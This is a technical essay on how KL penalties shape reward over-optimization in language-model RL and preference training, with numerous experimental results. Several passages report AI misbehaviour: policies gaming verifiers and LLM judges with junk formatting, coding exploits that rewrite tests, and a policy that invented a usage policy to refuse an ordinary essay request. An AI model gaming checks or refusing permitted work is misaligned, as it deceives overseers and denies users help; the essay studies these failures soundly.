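In *MCPO*, Liao, Gao and colleagues (2026) looked for damage on the easiest problems. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model with DAPO, a widely used variant of GRPO that has no KL penalty. They call a prompt mastered when all 16 sampled responses are correct. These responses have zero advantage, so nothing in the loss keeps the policy from changing on that prompt when training on other prompts updates the shared weights. Mastered prompts grew to about a quarter of each batch. When they were retested after one more training step, average accuracy had dropped to about 95%.

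Much of that drop may come from selection rather than drift. A policy that solves a problem 95% of the time will still get all 16 samples right in 44% of cases. If true success rates were spread evenly from 0 to 1, prompts with 16 correct samples would have an average success rate of 94.4%, and an unchanged policy would show the whole drop when sampled again. Liao and colleagues found that success rates cluster near 0 and 1, which makes the expected drop smaller. Under one common U-shaped distribution, the average would be 97.1%. Sampling the same policy twice would separate this selection effect from real drift, but the paper describes no such control.

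The remedy, Mastery-Consolidated Policy Optimization (MCPO), adds a KL penalty on mastered prompts only. The penalty applies only when a gradient step changes a token's log-probability by more than 0.01. The anchor is the policy from just before the update, not the starting model, so a token's probability could change by a factor of 2.7 over 100 steps without any penalty.

The table gives the percentage of competition problems that the 8-billion-parameter model solved on a single attempt.

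| | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AMC 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAPO | 40.0 | 30.8 | 84.4 |
| With more weight on mostly solved prompts | 40.4 | 31.7 | 84.1 |
| With the penalty on mastered prompts | 44.2 | 33.8 | 86.3 |
| Complete MCPO, with both changes | 44.6 | 33.3 | 86.6 |

The penalty produced nearly all of the improvement. The samples are small, since AIME has 30 problems a year and the gain of 4.2 points is ten more correct answers in 240 attempts. But full MCPO also improved all three scores for a 14-billion-parameter model. It also left fewer prompts with no correct samples, so anchoring the easy prompts did not hold back learning on the hard ones.

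*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* also reports an experiment without a KL penalty, but with a different pattern of losses. It divided competition problems from the MATH dataset into five groups by how well the starting model did on them. Between steps 250 and 1,000, accuracy rose from 87.0% to 87.9% in the easiest group but fell in the other four. The largest fall was in the second-easiest group, from 76.2% to 73.9%, while the hardest group lost 0.9 percentage points.

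Neither experiment varied the penalty with difficulty the way APO does, but together they suggest that loosening the penalty on some examples may do its damage on others. A developer who weakened the penalty on hard problems and checked only those problems could miss losses on problems the model used to solve.

### The KL penalty in large training runs

Developers of large models mostly set the penalty for a whole run or a whole domain. According to *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, recent work with verifiers has generally dropped the penalty to let the policy move further from the starting model. The paper gives GLM-4.5 and Olmo as examples and says that the Kimi team kept the penalty to stabilize training. *Aryabhata 2* (2026), a report on a science and mathematics model, says the penalty was dropped because the policy and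 the reference model did not fit together in the memory of two GPUs.

A KL penalty that stabilizes training may not protect against long-term drift. In *Target Policy Optimization* (2026), GRPO collapsed under sparse rewards when small models were trained from scratch without a KL term. The term that prevented the collapse anchored the policy to a recent version of itself, because there was no starting model worth preserving.

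*DeepSeek-V3.2* found it helpful to vary the penalty by domain, a middle option between a uniform penalty and a per-example one, but its discussion of the penalty lists no coefficients. DeepSeek used rule-based rewards for reasoning and agent tasks, and a reward model with a separate scoring guide for each prompt on general tasks. Setting β by domain would let a developer loosen the penalty where the checks are strictest. Neither a problem's difficulty nor disagreement with the reference model can indicate where that is.

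Varying the penalty over time can also improve capability, without leaving any group of examples less protected than the rest. In *OThink-MR1*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) lowered β from 0.01 to 0 over the first 30% of training on geometry problems, then raised it to 0.02. A 2-billion-parameter model reached 34.4% accuracy, compared with 30.2% at the best constant β. β averaged about 0.0085, close to the best constant value of 0.01, so the timing of the penalty probably mattered more than its average strength. For the simpler task of counting objects in images, they used a much stronger penalty, with β between 0.04 and 0.1.

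### Do checkable rewards make loosening safer?

In the coding example, the exploit earned a higher score than the honest answer, so lowering β favored the exploit. A pass-or-fail verifier that accepts both answers removes this advantage by scoring them equally, so at the optimum their ratio stays as it was in the reference model. *Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) uses as its baseline the known result that, at the optimum, the share of accepted answers that are hacks is the same for every β above zero.

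The total amount of hacking can still rise. Suppose the reference model fails on nearly every attempt at a hard coding task, finds an exploit 0.1% of the time and solves the task honestly 0.01% of the time. At β = 0.2, the optimum uses the exploit on 13% of attempts and solves the task honestly on 1.3%. At β = 0.1, the figures are 87% and 8.7%. The ratio of exploits to honest solutions is ten to one in both cases, but with the weaker penalty the model cheats on most attempts instead of failing on most of them. If the reference model had found the honest solution ten times as often as the exploit, the same change in β would have been a large gain.

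Training a real network also changes the ratio, because all prompts share the same weights. Li, Pandey and Chen measured this exactly in a tiny model trained on 64 multiplication problems. Their verifier accepted the right answer and one wrong answer to each problem. Before reinforcement learning, 12.8% of accepted answers were wrong. When each wrong answer was accepted on only one problem, training without a KL penalty reduced this share to 2.5%, because training on the problems where the answer was rejected lowered its probability everywhere. When the same wrong answer was accepted on every problem, the share averaged 16.0%, with runs ranging from 2% to 56%. At a higher learning rate, it rose by 60 percentage points.

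They then varied β in the case where each wrong answer passed on only one problem. Setting β to 0.3 kept the share of wrong answers at its starting level and reduced true accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%. The KL penalty preserved errors that training would otherwise have removed. It helps only if the starting model has a larger share of correct answers among those accepted than training would produce. Rewriting a test works on many coding tasks, so it resembles the wrong answer that passed on every problem. If a weaker penalty on hard tasks let the policy learn that exploit, the policy could also start using it on tasks with the full penalty, because all tasks share the same weights.

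*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* offers the clearest comparison in ordinary language models. It trained two Qwen models on GSM8K word problems and checked answers with either a fixed rule or a small language model as judge. The figures are true accuracy on held-out problems, in percent.

| | Rule, 0.5B | Rule, 1.5B | Judge, 0.5B | Judge, 1.5B |
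|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 3.0 | 37.5 | 3.0 | 37.5 |
| No KL penalty | 52.1 | 72.9 | 20.7 | 1.9 |
| KL penalty | 44.2 | 72.4 | 24.2 | 55.5 |

The KL penalty reduced accuracy or made little difference with the fixed rule, but with the judge, the larger model lost almost all of its ability without the penalty. Policies learned to exploit the judge with extra brackets and invented HTML tags, even though it had the correct answer. A developer who drops the penalty because it does not help with rule-checked mathematics could therefore get a very different result after replacing the rule with a judge. Gradient regularization, the paper's proposed alternative, beat the KL penalty in all four cases.

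Models can game even a verifier that looks strict. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026) gave models tasks that require a general rule and found that GPT-5 and Olmo 3, both trained with verifiers, often passed without stating one. GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, which had no such training, did not use this shortcut. In controlled training runs, the shortcut emerged when the verifier checked only whether the output fit the given examples. Also testing the output on logically equivalent versions of the task eliminated the shortcut.

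A more accurate verifier can also stop reward hacking from increasing during training. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained policies against two language-model verifiers, one that agreed with a panel of stronger judges 76–82% of the time and another that agreed 92% of the time. With the weaker verifier, the policy's quality peaked at step 200 while its training reward kept rising. With the stronger one, quality improved until the end of training, and the share of newly credited answers that were wrong showed no upward trend.

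A KL penalty helps less when the reward has no outside check. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) rewarded models for signals such as their own confidence and compared training without a KL penalty (β = 0) to training with a small one (β = 0.005). For most of these rewards, the penalty delayed the collapse of the model's responses but did not prevent it.

All of these experiments applied the same β to every prompt. They show that the penalty's usefulness depends on how easily the policy can exploit the verifier, but they do not measure the effect of removing the penalty only for hard prompts.

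## Reward over-optimization: what the scaling experiments say about loosening

A policy can usually move some distance from the reference model before it starts to exploit errors in the reward, and several experiments have measured how far. They apply the same KL penalty to every prompt, so they do not directly test loosening it unevenly. They do show the average effect of a looser penalty and what determines how much divergence is safe.

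### Gold reward rises, then falls

These experiments follow a design from Gao and colleagues, who used a gold reward model with 6 billion parameters to label 100,000 pairs of responses. They then trained proxies of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90% of those labels. The gold model could score any response cheaply, so they could track the gold reward throughout training, which would have been too expensive with human labelers.

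They optimized each proxy in two ways. One was reinforcement learning with PPO. The other was best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Its KL divergence from the starting policy is log n − (n − 1)/n, or 5.9 nats for n = 1,000. With d = √KL, two simple formulas fitted the gain in gold reward:

best-of-n: R = d(α − b·d);

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − b·log d).

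Here α sets how quickly the gold reward rises at first, and b sets how quickly that rise slows and reverses as d grows. (The paper writes b as β, but it is unrelated to the penalty strength.) Over-optimization begins at the peak of each curve, which is at d = α/(2b) for best-of-n and at log d = α/b − 1 for reinforcement learning. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000, or 10 nats.

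Larger proxies and more training data raised the gold reward and reduced over-optimization. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance.

Reinforcement learning moved much further from the starting model, measured by KL, than best-of-n did for the same gain. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) had already found this with human labelers. They judged the two methods' summaries to be similar in quality at the same average reward, although the reinforcement learning policy had the higher KL. A KL budget that is safe for one method may therefore be wrong for another.

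Simple random errors in the proxy cannot explain the fall in gold reward. Gao and colleagues show that if gold rewards and errors are independent and normally distributed, the expected gold reward keeps rising with the proxy reward, only more slowly. If the errors vary as much as the gold reward does, it rises half as fast. For the gold reward to fall, the errors must break these assumptions, for example by growing as the policy leaves the data on which the reward model was accurate. Loosening the penalty on a group with purely random errors would therefore waste some of the extra movement, while loosening it on a group with systematic errors could make the policy worse.

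### Does the penalty do more than stop training early?

Gao and colleagues also trained a 1.2-billion-parameter policy with several strengths of KL penalty. The gold reward at a given KL divergence was about the same for every strength. A stronger penalty only made the policy stop changing sooner, so they compared its effect to early stopping.

The formula for the optimum helps explain this result. The KL-penalized optimum earns the highest proxy reward possible at its level of divergence, but not necessarily more gold reward than other policies at that level. In the experiment, the penalty raised the proxy reward at a given KL but produced no measurable gain in gold reward.

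There is a serious objection to the concern about loosening. If the penalty only has the effect of stopping training early, weakening it is equivalent to training for longer, and a developer could restore any lost protection by choosing an earlier checkpoint.

A recent experiment supports the objection. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model against a 14-billion-parameter judge and used a much larger model as the gold judge. They tried penalty strengths of 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1, and every policy showed similar reward hacking. However, even the strongest penalty was fairly weak. The training scaled each group's scores to a standard deviation of one, so at β = 0.1 an advantage of one standard deviation adds about 10 to a response's log-odds at the optimum. The same increase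 made the exploit dominant in the coding example.

Gao and colleagues warn that their result could be particularly sensitive to the training settings. They also note that PPO's limit on each update slows the drift from the starting model. An explicit penalty may add little when something else already limits that drift.

*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* provides the best evidence against the objection. One of its experiments used early stopping in every run, with or without a KL penalty, so any benefit of the penalty had to come from something other than early stopping. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that Qwen 2.5 models won against reference responses, as judged by GPT-4.1 Nano.

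| | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 12.8 | 20.6 | 26.3 |
| No penalty | 12.8 | 21.7 | 44.2 |
| KL penalty | 16.9 | 27.6 | 52.8 |
| KL penalty with reference resets | 17.4 | 27.1 | 49.2 |
| Gradient regularization | 18.5 | 29.2 | 59.2 |

The KL penalty beat early stopping alone by 4 to 9 percentage points. The comparison slightly favors the penalty, because the researchers tuned its strength and the runs without it had no equivalent setting to tune. The experiments made only one update per batch, so PPO-style clipping never took effect. That may be why the penalty mattered more here than it did for Gao and colleagues.

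Clipping does not always prevent over-optimization. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) replaced the KL penalty with a bonus for varied output. On a 2.8-billion-parameter model, the policy drifted further with each update and eventually over-optimized, even with an extremely tight clipping range of 0.0001. Runs with a KL penalty stayed stable at a higher learning rate. Models with 1 billion and 6.9 billion parameters reached similar KL divergences without an immediate collapse, so the same divergence can harm some models more than others.

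Even within a single model, the gold reward depends on the path training takes as well as on KL. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the reference resets described earlier gave a better trade-off between gold reward and KL than any fixed β did. The early-stopping account may therefore hold for some training set-ups, but it does not hold in general.

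### Stopping the whole run or one group of prompts

Even if the early-stopping account were right, it would not settle the question for per-example anchoring. Weakening the penalty on a few prompts would be like training for longer on those prompts alone, but the developer still has to choose one checkpoint for all prompts. Scores on the loosened prompts could be well past their peak while scores on the rest were still improving. If the developer chose the checkpoint with the best average score, the other prompts would mostly determine that choice because there are more of them.

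Early stopping also requires a good measure of quality, and even a gold judge can give bad responses high scores. Liu and colleagues trained other policies against judges that reasoned before scoring. These policies also earned high scores from the gold judge, but one did so by refusing ordinary requests, such as one for a 350-word essay about personal habits. It invented a usage policy that prohibited the request, then praised its own refusal. A developer who used the gold score to decide when to stop would have kept training. The trained policy also scored about 90% against Gemini 2.0 Flash on a creative-writing benchmark with a different judge.

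### The same hump in DPO

DPO also over-optimizes, even though it has no separate reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on 92,000 pairs of Reddit summaries. They compared DPO with IPO and SLiC, two related methods with different loss functions, and tried seven values of β for each method. GPT-4 compared the policies' summaries with human-written ones on 256 held-out posts.

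For all three methods, the win rate rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. Policies with a loose KL budget did best after only a quarter of one pass through the data, then got worse as they moved further from the reference model. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning also fitted these win rates well. A quadratic in d fitted about as well, so the rise and fall is better established than the exact shape of the curve. Further runs with a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model on Anthropic-HH showed the same trend.

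The smallest model moved furthest at a given β and began to over-optimize almost immediately. The 6.9-billion-parameter model was less prone to over-optimization and showed little or none with IPO. No single β or KL budget is therefore safe for every model. Gao and colleagues, by contrast, found that policy size hardly affected over-optimization in reinforcement learning. However, *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) points out that they tested only two sizes.

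Developers also can't easily tell from DPO's training statistics when to stop training. After controlling for model size, Rafailov and colleagues found little or no relationship between a policy's win rate and either its loss or its accuracy at ranking held-out pairs. Developers therefore need to sample and judge the policy's responses.

DPO over-optimizes partly because preference pairs leave much of the policy undetermined. If a prompt has three possible responses, and two labels compare the first two and contradict each other, the loss is lowest whenever the policy gives those two responses equal probability. The loss is the same whether the policy splits all its probability between them or puts nearly all of it on the third response, which nobody has judged. In a small simulated task, Rafailov and colleagues saw DPO, IPO and SLiC all shift substantial probability to sequences outside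 the training data. The pattern was similar at β = 0.01, 0.1 and 0.5.

Per-pair methods such as HyPO and ε-DPO change the anchor only on the margin between two labeled responses. Restoring the reference margin or raising β on that pair would not necessarily keep the rest of the policy from changing. Loosening a pair could also damage responses outside the dataset, which a check on the pairs alone would miss.

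A small KL budget does not guarantee good behavior either. Rafailov and colleagues found that, at every model size, response length explained more of the policy's change under a small budget than under a large one. They suggest that a policy relies more on simple features when its budget is small. So tightening the anchor on doubtful pairs could reduce the policy's total change but increase the share of it explained by length.

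### How much divergence the data support

Gao and colleagues showed that more preference data reduces over-optimization, but they did not find a clean rule for how much. In September 2026, Aouad and colleagues proposed one. In their model, the gain in gold reward over the starting policy can be no more than

σ · √( 2 · min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } ).

Here σ is the standard deviation of gold reward across responses, K is the KL budget and M is the number of comparisons in the preference data. The parameter p is the chance that a given response is relevant to a given prompt, which describes how widely the data apply.

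The bound has two parts, one from the KL budget and one from the data. With a KL budget of K, a policy's gain is at most K/t + tσ²/2 for any t > 0, and minimizing over t gives σ√(2K). For the data, M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM are relevant to a typical prompt. The policy has no information about the quality of any other response, so it can do no better than pick the best of those 2pM. If rewards are normally distributed, the best of them exceeds the average by at most σ√(2·log(1 + 2pM)).

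The smaller limit applies, so once K reaches log(1 + 2pM), further divergence cannot raise the maximum gain, though it can still let the policy exploit errors in the proxy. Aouad and colleagues therefore recommend that the KL budget grow roughly as log(pM). They also prove that, with a suitable dataset and proxy, the gain can be of the same order as the bound.

| Comparisons (p = 0.01) | Relevant responses, 2pM | Supported KL budget | Maximum gain |
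|---|---|---|---|
| 300,000 | 6,000 | 8.7 nats | 4.2σ |
| 300 | 6 | 1.9 nats | 2.0σ |

A thousandfold cut in data therefore halves the maximum gain but lowers the supported budget by more than three-quarters. In the earlier coding example, halving β raised the divergence to 6.4 nats, which is within the larger budget but more than three times the smaller one. The value of p is illustrative, and it matters most when data are scarce. With p = 0.001, the two budgets fall to 6.4 and 0.5 nats.

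To test the predicted effect of data, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model and proxies with 0.6 billion to 4 billion parameters. They increased M from 600 to 300,000 and measured the best gold reward that each proxy could achieve on 128 new prompts. With the smallest proxy, a curve proportional to √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 99.0% for log M and 80.3% for √M. The pattern also held, somewhat less tightly, when they added enough noise to change a third of the labels.

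These tests are a limited guide to training because they only selected or reweighted responses from the starting model. Training a policy typically uses more KL for the same gain. Aouad and colleagues also used the gold scores to find each proxy's peak, so their results apply to a developer who knows exactly when to stop. The smaller dataset in the table, with 300 comparisons, is below the range they tested. The noise in their labels was also random. If labelers consistently reward an exploit, collecting more of their labels will not make a larger KL budget safe.

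### Evidence and disagreement are different things

In the bound, the KL budget depends on the amount of relevant evidence, but not on disagreement between the reference model and the labels. Aouad and colleagues assume that the starting policy contains no information about which responses are better, so its disagreement with a label is uninformative in their model. A real reference model often does contain such information, and the bound does not show when that information should count.

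*Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) gives a simple example of over-optimization caused by sparse data. Three possible responses have true rewards of 1, 0 and 0. Labelers compare the first response with the second 1,000 times, but with the third only once. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the third response wins that single comparison with probability 1/(1 + e), or about 27%. If it wins, a reward model that fits the data perfectly gives it an infinitely higher reward than the first, and no finite KL penalty can outweigh that. In practice, training stops before the gap becomes infinite, but the third response can still have the highest learned reward.

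The error occurred because the third response had only one label. The same error could occur whether or not the reference model agreed with that label. HyPO's rule uses the reference margin but not the number of comparisons behind a label, so it would treat a preference that 1,000 people confirmed the same way as one that a single person expressed.

Aouad and colleagues define K as an average over all prompts, so applying their bound to a subset of prompts extends their work. The natural version would replace pM with the number of comparisons relevant to that subset. The budget depends on the logarithm of this number, so having moderately less data makes little difference. For instance, about 45% of UltraFeedback's pairs are disagreement pairs. If only those pairs were informative about prompts of that kind, the supported budget would be at most 0.8 nats lower than with the full dataset.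 If only a hundredth of the data were relevant to a group, its budget could be up to 4.6 nats lower. A small, unusual group is therefore a much worse candidate for loosening than a large one, unless labelers have covered it well.

### Dividing a KL budget among prompts

Scarce data is a reason to keep some budgets small, but it doesn't require giving every prompt the same budget. An example with invented coefficients shows when an uneven division helps. Suppose the gain in gold reward on each prompt follows Gao and colleagues' best-of-n formula with b = 0.1, so that R = d(α − 0.1d), and the average KL must be 9 nats.

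One option is to give every prompt 9 nats of KL. Another is to loosen the anchor on 10% of prompts so that they reach 54 nats, and tighten it on the rest so that they stay at 4. Both average 9 nats. The table shows the average gain in gold reward for each option.

| | Equal budgets | Uneven budgets |
|---|---|---|
| α = 1 on every prompt | 2.10 | 1.63 |
| α = 3 on the loosened 10% | 2.70 | 3.10 |
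| α = 3 and b = 0.3 on the loosened 10% | 2.52 | 2.02 |

If all prompts are alike, equal budgets do better than unequal ones. The gain, written in terms of KL, is α√KL − 0.1·KL. The second term, the loss from over-optimization, averages 0.9 however the developer divides the budget. The first term grows more slowly as KL rises, so the extra nats on the loosened prompts add less than the other prompts lose. Equal budgets also do better for identical prompts under the reinforcement learning formula, as long as the gold reward stays above its starting level.

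Uneven budgets can do better than equal ones if the loosened prompts have more to gain. The break-even point in this example is α = 2.07, which means the loosened prompts need about twice the usual initial gain. At α = 3, the best division gives them 45 nats and the others 5, for an average gain of 3.12. The argument for adaptive anchoring is that an equal budget wastes divergence on prompts where the policy has little to learn.

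In the last row, the proxy is also less reliable on the loosened prompts. With b = 0.3, their gold reward peaks at 25 nats, so 54 nats is well past the peak. Uneven budgets stop helping once b exceeds about 0.19 on those prompts, so less than doubling the over-optimization term cancels the advantage of a threefold initial gain. A developer needs to know both how much the loosened prompts can gain and how quickly the proxy fails on them, and disagreement with the reference model measures neither.

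The example also shows that the tightened prompts can lose more than the loosened ones. In the first row, the gain falls from 2.10 to 1.60 on the tightened prompts, but only to 1.95 on the loosened ones. If the developer let 10% of prompts reach 54 nats and left the others at 9, the average gain would fall only from 2.10 to 2.08, although the average KL would rise to 13.5 nats. On curves this smooth, going somewhat past the peak reduces the gain only slightly. In the coding example, by contrast, halving β cut the gold reward from 0.87 to 0.04. If a few prompts behaved like that, the drop would hardly show in a curve fitted to the average or in ε-DPO's trade-off between KL and win rate.

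Individual prompts can differ greatly from the average curve. Gao and colleagues give the example of the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Choosing the best of 10 responses by proxy score produced "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was a description of a tornado, which scored −0.34, and the best of 30,000 was about a pothole and scored 0.55. Because the gold score fell and then rose again, a developer could not have found a safe budget from this prompt alone. A developer may be able to estimate α and b for a large group of similar prompts, but probably not for a single preference pair, which is the level at which HyPO and ε-DPO adjust the anchor.

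## Difficult and mislabeled pairs: when the starting model is right to disagree

The first condition for concentrated harm is that the loosened examples contain more errors than the others. Disagreement pairs may meet this condition, depending on how well the reference model ranks responses. If it ranks them well, its disagreement often means the label is wrong, but a model that ranks them no better than chance disagrees with correct and incorrect labels equally often.

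### The share of disagreement pairs with a wrong label

Let n be the share of labels that are wrong, and r the chance that the reference model gives the better response the higher probability. Assume for now that the two make their errors independently. The reference model then disagrees with a wrong label on n·r of all pairs and with a correct label on (1 − n)(1 − r) of them. (If both are wrong, they agree.) The share of disagreement pairs with a wrong label is therefore

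n·r / [ n·r + (1 − n)(1 − r) ].

The table shows the result when 20% of all labels are wrong.

| Reference accuracy, r | Disagreement pairs, as a share of all pairs | Wrong labels among disagreement pairs | Wrong labels among the other pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 56% | 14% | 27% |
| 50% | 50% | 20% | 20% |
| 60% | 44% | 27% | 14% |
| 80% | 32% | 50% | 6% |

A better reference model disagrees with the labels less often, but when it does, the label is more likely to be wrong. Once the model is as accurate as the labels, half of the pairs they disagree on are mislabeled. This creates a tension within HyPO, whose full version uses a stronger reference model but ignores its disagreements, even though they are more informative.

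### How well reference models rank responses

*Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* measured how often 14 open models, from GPT-2 to chat models with 7 billion parameters, gave the preferred response the higher probability. It sampled 1,000 pairs from each dataset. DPO and HyPO use the summed log-probability of a response, so the relevant figures for them are in the first column.

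| Agreement with the labels | Summed log-probability | Average per token |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic GPT-J (model-written answers) | 66–80% | 57–95% |
| Anthropic-HH, test set | 46–47% | 50–53% |
| AlpacaFarm (several human raters per pair) | 39–42% | 50–56% |
| Stanford Human Preferences, training set | 35–36% | 56–60% |
| Stanford Human Preferences, test set | 23–25% | 41–45% |

These figures measure how often the models agree with the labels, some of which may be wrong. If a model agrees with the labels at rate a, and a fraction n of the labels are wrong, then the model is right at rate r = (a − n)/(1 − 2n). As long as most labels are right, agreement below 50% means r is also below 50%.

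On every dataset except the synthetic one, the reference margin therefore favored the worse response more often than the better one. Disagreement pairs would then contain a smaller share of wrong labels than the other pairs, the opposite of what the concern requires. For example, if a quarter of Anthropic-HH labels are wrong, 46% agreement implies an r of 42%, and about 19% of disagreement pairs would be mislabeled, compared with 32% of the rest.

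Length is the likely cause, as with HyPO's disagreement pairs, because the preferred response is usually longer. GPT-2 is far worse at assessing quality than the larger models, yet it scored within about two points of each of them on these datasets, so the ranking must depend mostly on something GPT-2 captures equally well. Averaging over tokens brought agreement close to chance on Anthropic-HH and AlpacaFarm, so correcting for length removes the bias there, but the reference model still does not rank responses reliably.

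In the synthetic dataset, a model's disagreement with a label can be a sign that the label is wrong. All but one of the models agreed with at least 81% of the labels when scored per token, and several agreed with about 94%. If 3% of the labels were wrong, nearly half of the pairs on which a model with 94% agreement disagreed would be mislabeled.

### How many labels are wrong

In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) estimated label noise with Cleanlab, a tool that flags suspicious labels. It flagged 1.4% of the labels in PKU-SafeRLHF, 3.6% in HelpSteer and 6.1% in UltraFeedback, but 39% in Anthropic-HH and 48% in Stanford Human Preferences.

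The two high figures probably overestimate how many pairs are wrongly ordered. Pan and colleagues scored responses one at a time, so a decent response that lost to an excellent one could look mislabeled. *RLTHF (2025)* gives a lower figure for Anthropic-HH, where its reward model disagreed with 25% of the labels, compared with 20% on TL;DR, a set of Reddit summaries. Some of those disagreements must be the reward model's mistakes.

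HyPO reports that about 45% of UltraFeedback pairs are disagreement pairs. If 6.1% of labels are wrong, as the noise estimate suggests, then r is 56%, and disagreement pairs are only slightly more likely to be mislabeled than the others (7.5% compared with 4.9%). Without the independence assumption, the mislabeled share of disagreement pairs could be higher, but even if they contained every wrong label in the dataset, it would be only 6.1/45, or 13.5%.

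In the coding and mathematics examples at the start, loosening helped overall if fewer than half of the loosened prompts had a wrong ranking. If mistakes did ten times as much harm, the limit dropped to 9%. The share of wrong rankings among UltraFeedback's disagreement pairs is far below the first limit and close to the second. Wrong labels are therefore a weak objection to HyPO on ordinary chat data, but a stronger one where a single bad lesson could do serious harm.

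However, the 6.1% may be too low. Cleanlab flags labels that don't fit the pattern of the rest, so it could miss an error that labelers make consistently, such as preferring the longer answer. If 20% of UltraFeedback labels were wrong, r would be 58% and 26% of disagreement pairs would be mislabeled.

### Errors with a common cause

The labels and the reference model may not make their errors independently. Pan and colleagues argue that label noise depends on the example, since people disagree more about complex or ambiguous prompts. This alone changes the calculation very little. Suppose half of the pairs are easy, with 5% wrong labels and a reference accuracy of 90%, and half are hard, with 35% wrong labels and a reference accuracy of 50%. The share of disagreement pairs with a wrong label is then 34%, compared with 37% if the formula uses the average label error rate and average reference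 accuracy.

Length could matter more, because it can make the labels and the reference model favor different responses. *RE-PO (2025)* describes a pair from an UltraFeedback-based dataset whose prompt asks for only a category number from 1 to 14. The rejected response gives the correct number, 13, and a short explanation. The preferred response also begins with 13, but then adds a long series of unrelated problems and solutions, many of them wrong. The added length makes a negative reference margin very likely, so HyPO would probably ignore the reference model for this pair.

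If most labeling mistakes favor the longer response in this way, most of them will fall among the disagreement pairs, and the share of wrong labels there will approach its ceiling. The pairs with the most negative reference margins, where HyPO loosens the anchor most, would be the worst affected. In Anthropic-HH, *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* found that pairs with very negative reference margins were much longer than those with very positive ones, where the preferred response was usually clearly better. This evidence comes from reading a few examples.

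Houliston, Pace and colleagues (2024) note in *Uncertainty-Penalized Direct Preference Optimization* that the reference model may be the only protection against a bad label on such a pair. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge the same risk in their caveat about noisy labels.

### Using the trained policy to find bad labels

The change in the policy's margin during training is a better warning sign than the reference margin. *PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) begins with ordinary DPO, then compares β · m on each pair with its running average, where m is again Δθ − Δref. A value far below the average suggests that the label contradicts what the policy has learned from other pairs, so the method gives more weight to a reversed version of the DPO loss. When the value is close to the average, the method gives some weight to a loss that discourages a strong preference either way.

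They tested the signal by flipping 20% of the labels. It rated a randomly chosen flipped pair as more suspicious than a randomly chosen unflipped one 73% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. If the scores of both groups follow bell curves of equal width, about 42% of the most suspicious fifth of pairs would be mislabeled. By comparison, if a reference model is right 60% of the time, 27% of the pairs where it disagrees with the label would be mislabeled. On unflipped data, the signal rated a pair whose label an independent reward model disagreed with as more suspicious than one whose label it agreed with 78% of the time.

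*Learning Where It Matters (2026)* reports a related pattern, in which flipped labels were more common among pairs whose margins were fragile during training.

Using the signal made training more robust to mislabeled pairs. With 30% of labels flipped, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with PLC-DPO won 62% of comparisons with a DPO model trained on the original labels. Of the five other methods tested, one won 57% and the rest won between 27% and 39%. The test used only 80 questions, and a reward model judged the answers.

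However, the method seems to respond to more than bad labels. When Cho and colleagues flipped only 5% of labels, the reversed loss received 26.5% of the weight. They suggest that natural labeling errors, ambiguous pairs and differences in length or style could contribute. They also warn that the signal may fail when the policy and the reference model share a systematic error. The value of m can also be low when the label is correct but the pair is too hard for the model to learn.

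### Training without the hardest examples

Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) studied this other cause in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*. They first measured when a policy learns each example, using pairs the policy had not trained on. An example's learned step is the step after which β · m stays above 0.4 for the rest of training.

Four models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, each trained on ten subsets, learned 300 UltraFeedback pairs in a very similar order across all 40 runs. Difficulty is therefore not just an accident of the random seed or the training sample.

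Tracking the learned step requires checking every example throughout training, so the researchers used a measure that takes less compute for whole datasets. They split the data in half, trained a model on each half with DPO, and calculated each model's loss on the other half. They did this for three random splits and averaged the three losses for each pair. Ranking pairs by this average closely matched ranking them by learned step, with correlations of 0.92 to 0.93.

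They then trained four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on UltraFeedback and on Argilla-7k, a smaller and cleaner dataset. All four did better on both datasets when training left out the hardest 40% or 50% of pairs. Presenting the remaining pairs from easy to hard worked about as well as shuffling them, so the benefit came mainly from the exclusion. The table gives win rates, in percent, on AlpacaEval 2 after training on UltraFeedback.

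| | Mistral-7B, length-adjusted | Mistral-7B, unadjusted | Llama-3-8B, length-adjusted | Llama-3-8B, unadjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, all pairs | 15.1 | 12.5 | 18.2 | 15.5 |
| DPO, with suspected labels flipped | 15.4 | 13.1 | 19.1 | 15.9 |
| DPO, easiest half only | 27.1 | 28.9 | 24.9 | 25.3 |

The gains are large but somewhat overstated. Gao, Li and colleagues chose the 50% cutoff using the same AlpacaEval prompts with a different judge, and took the plain DPO results from an earlier paper. They also say their method tends to favor longer responses.

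### Wrong labels or too little capacity?

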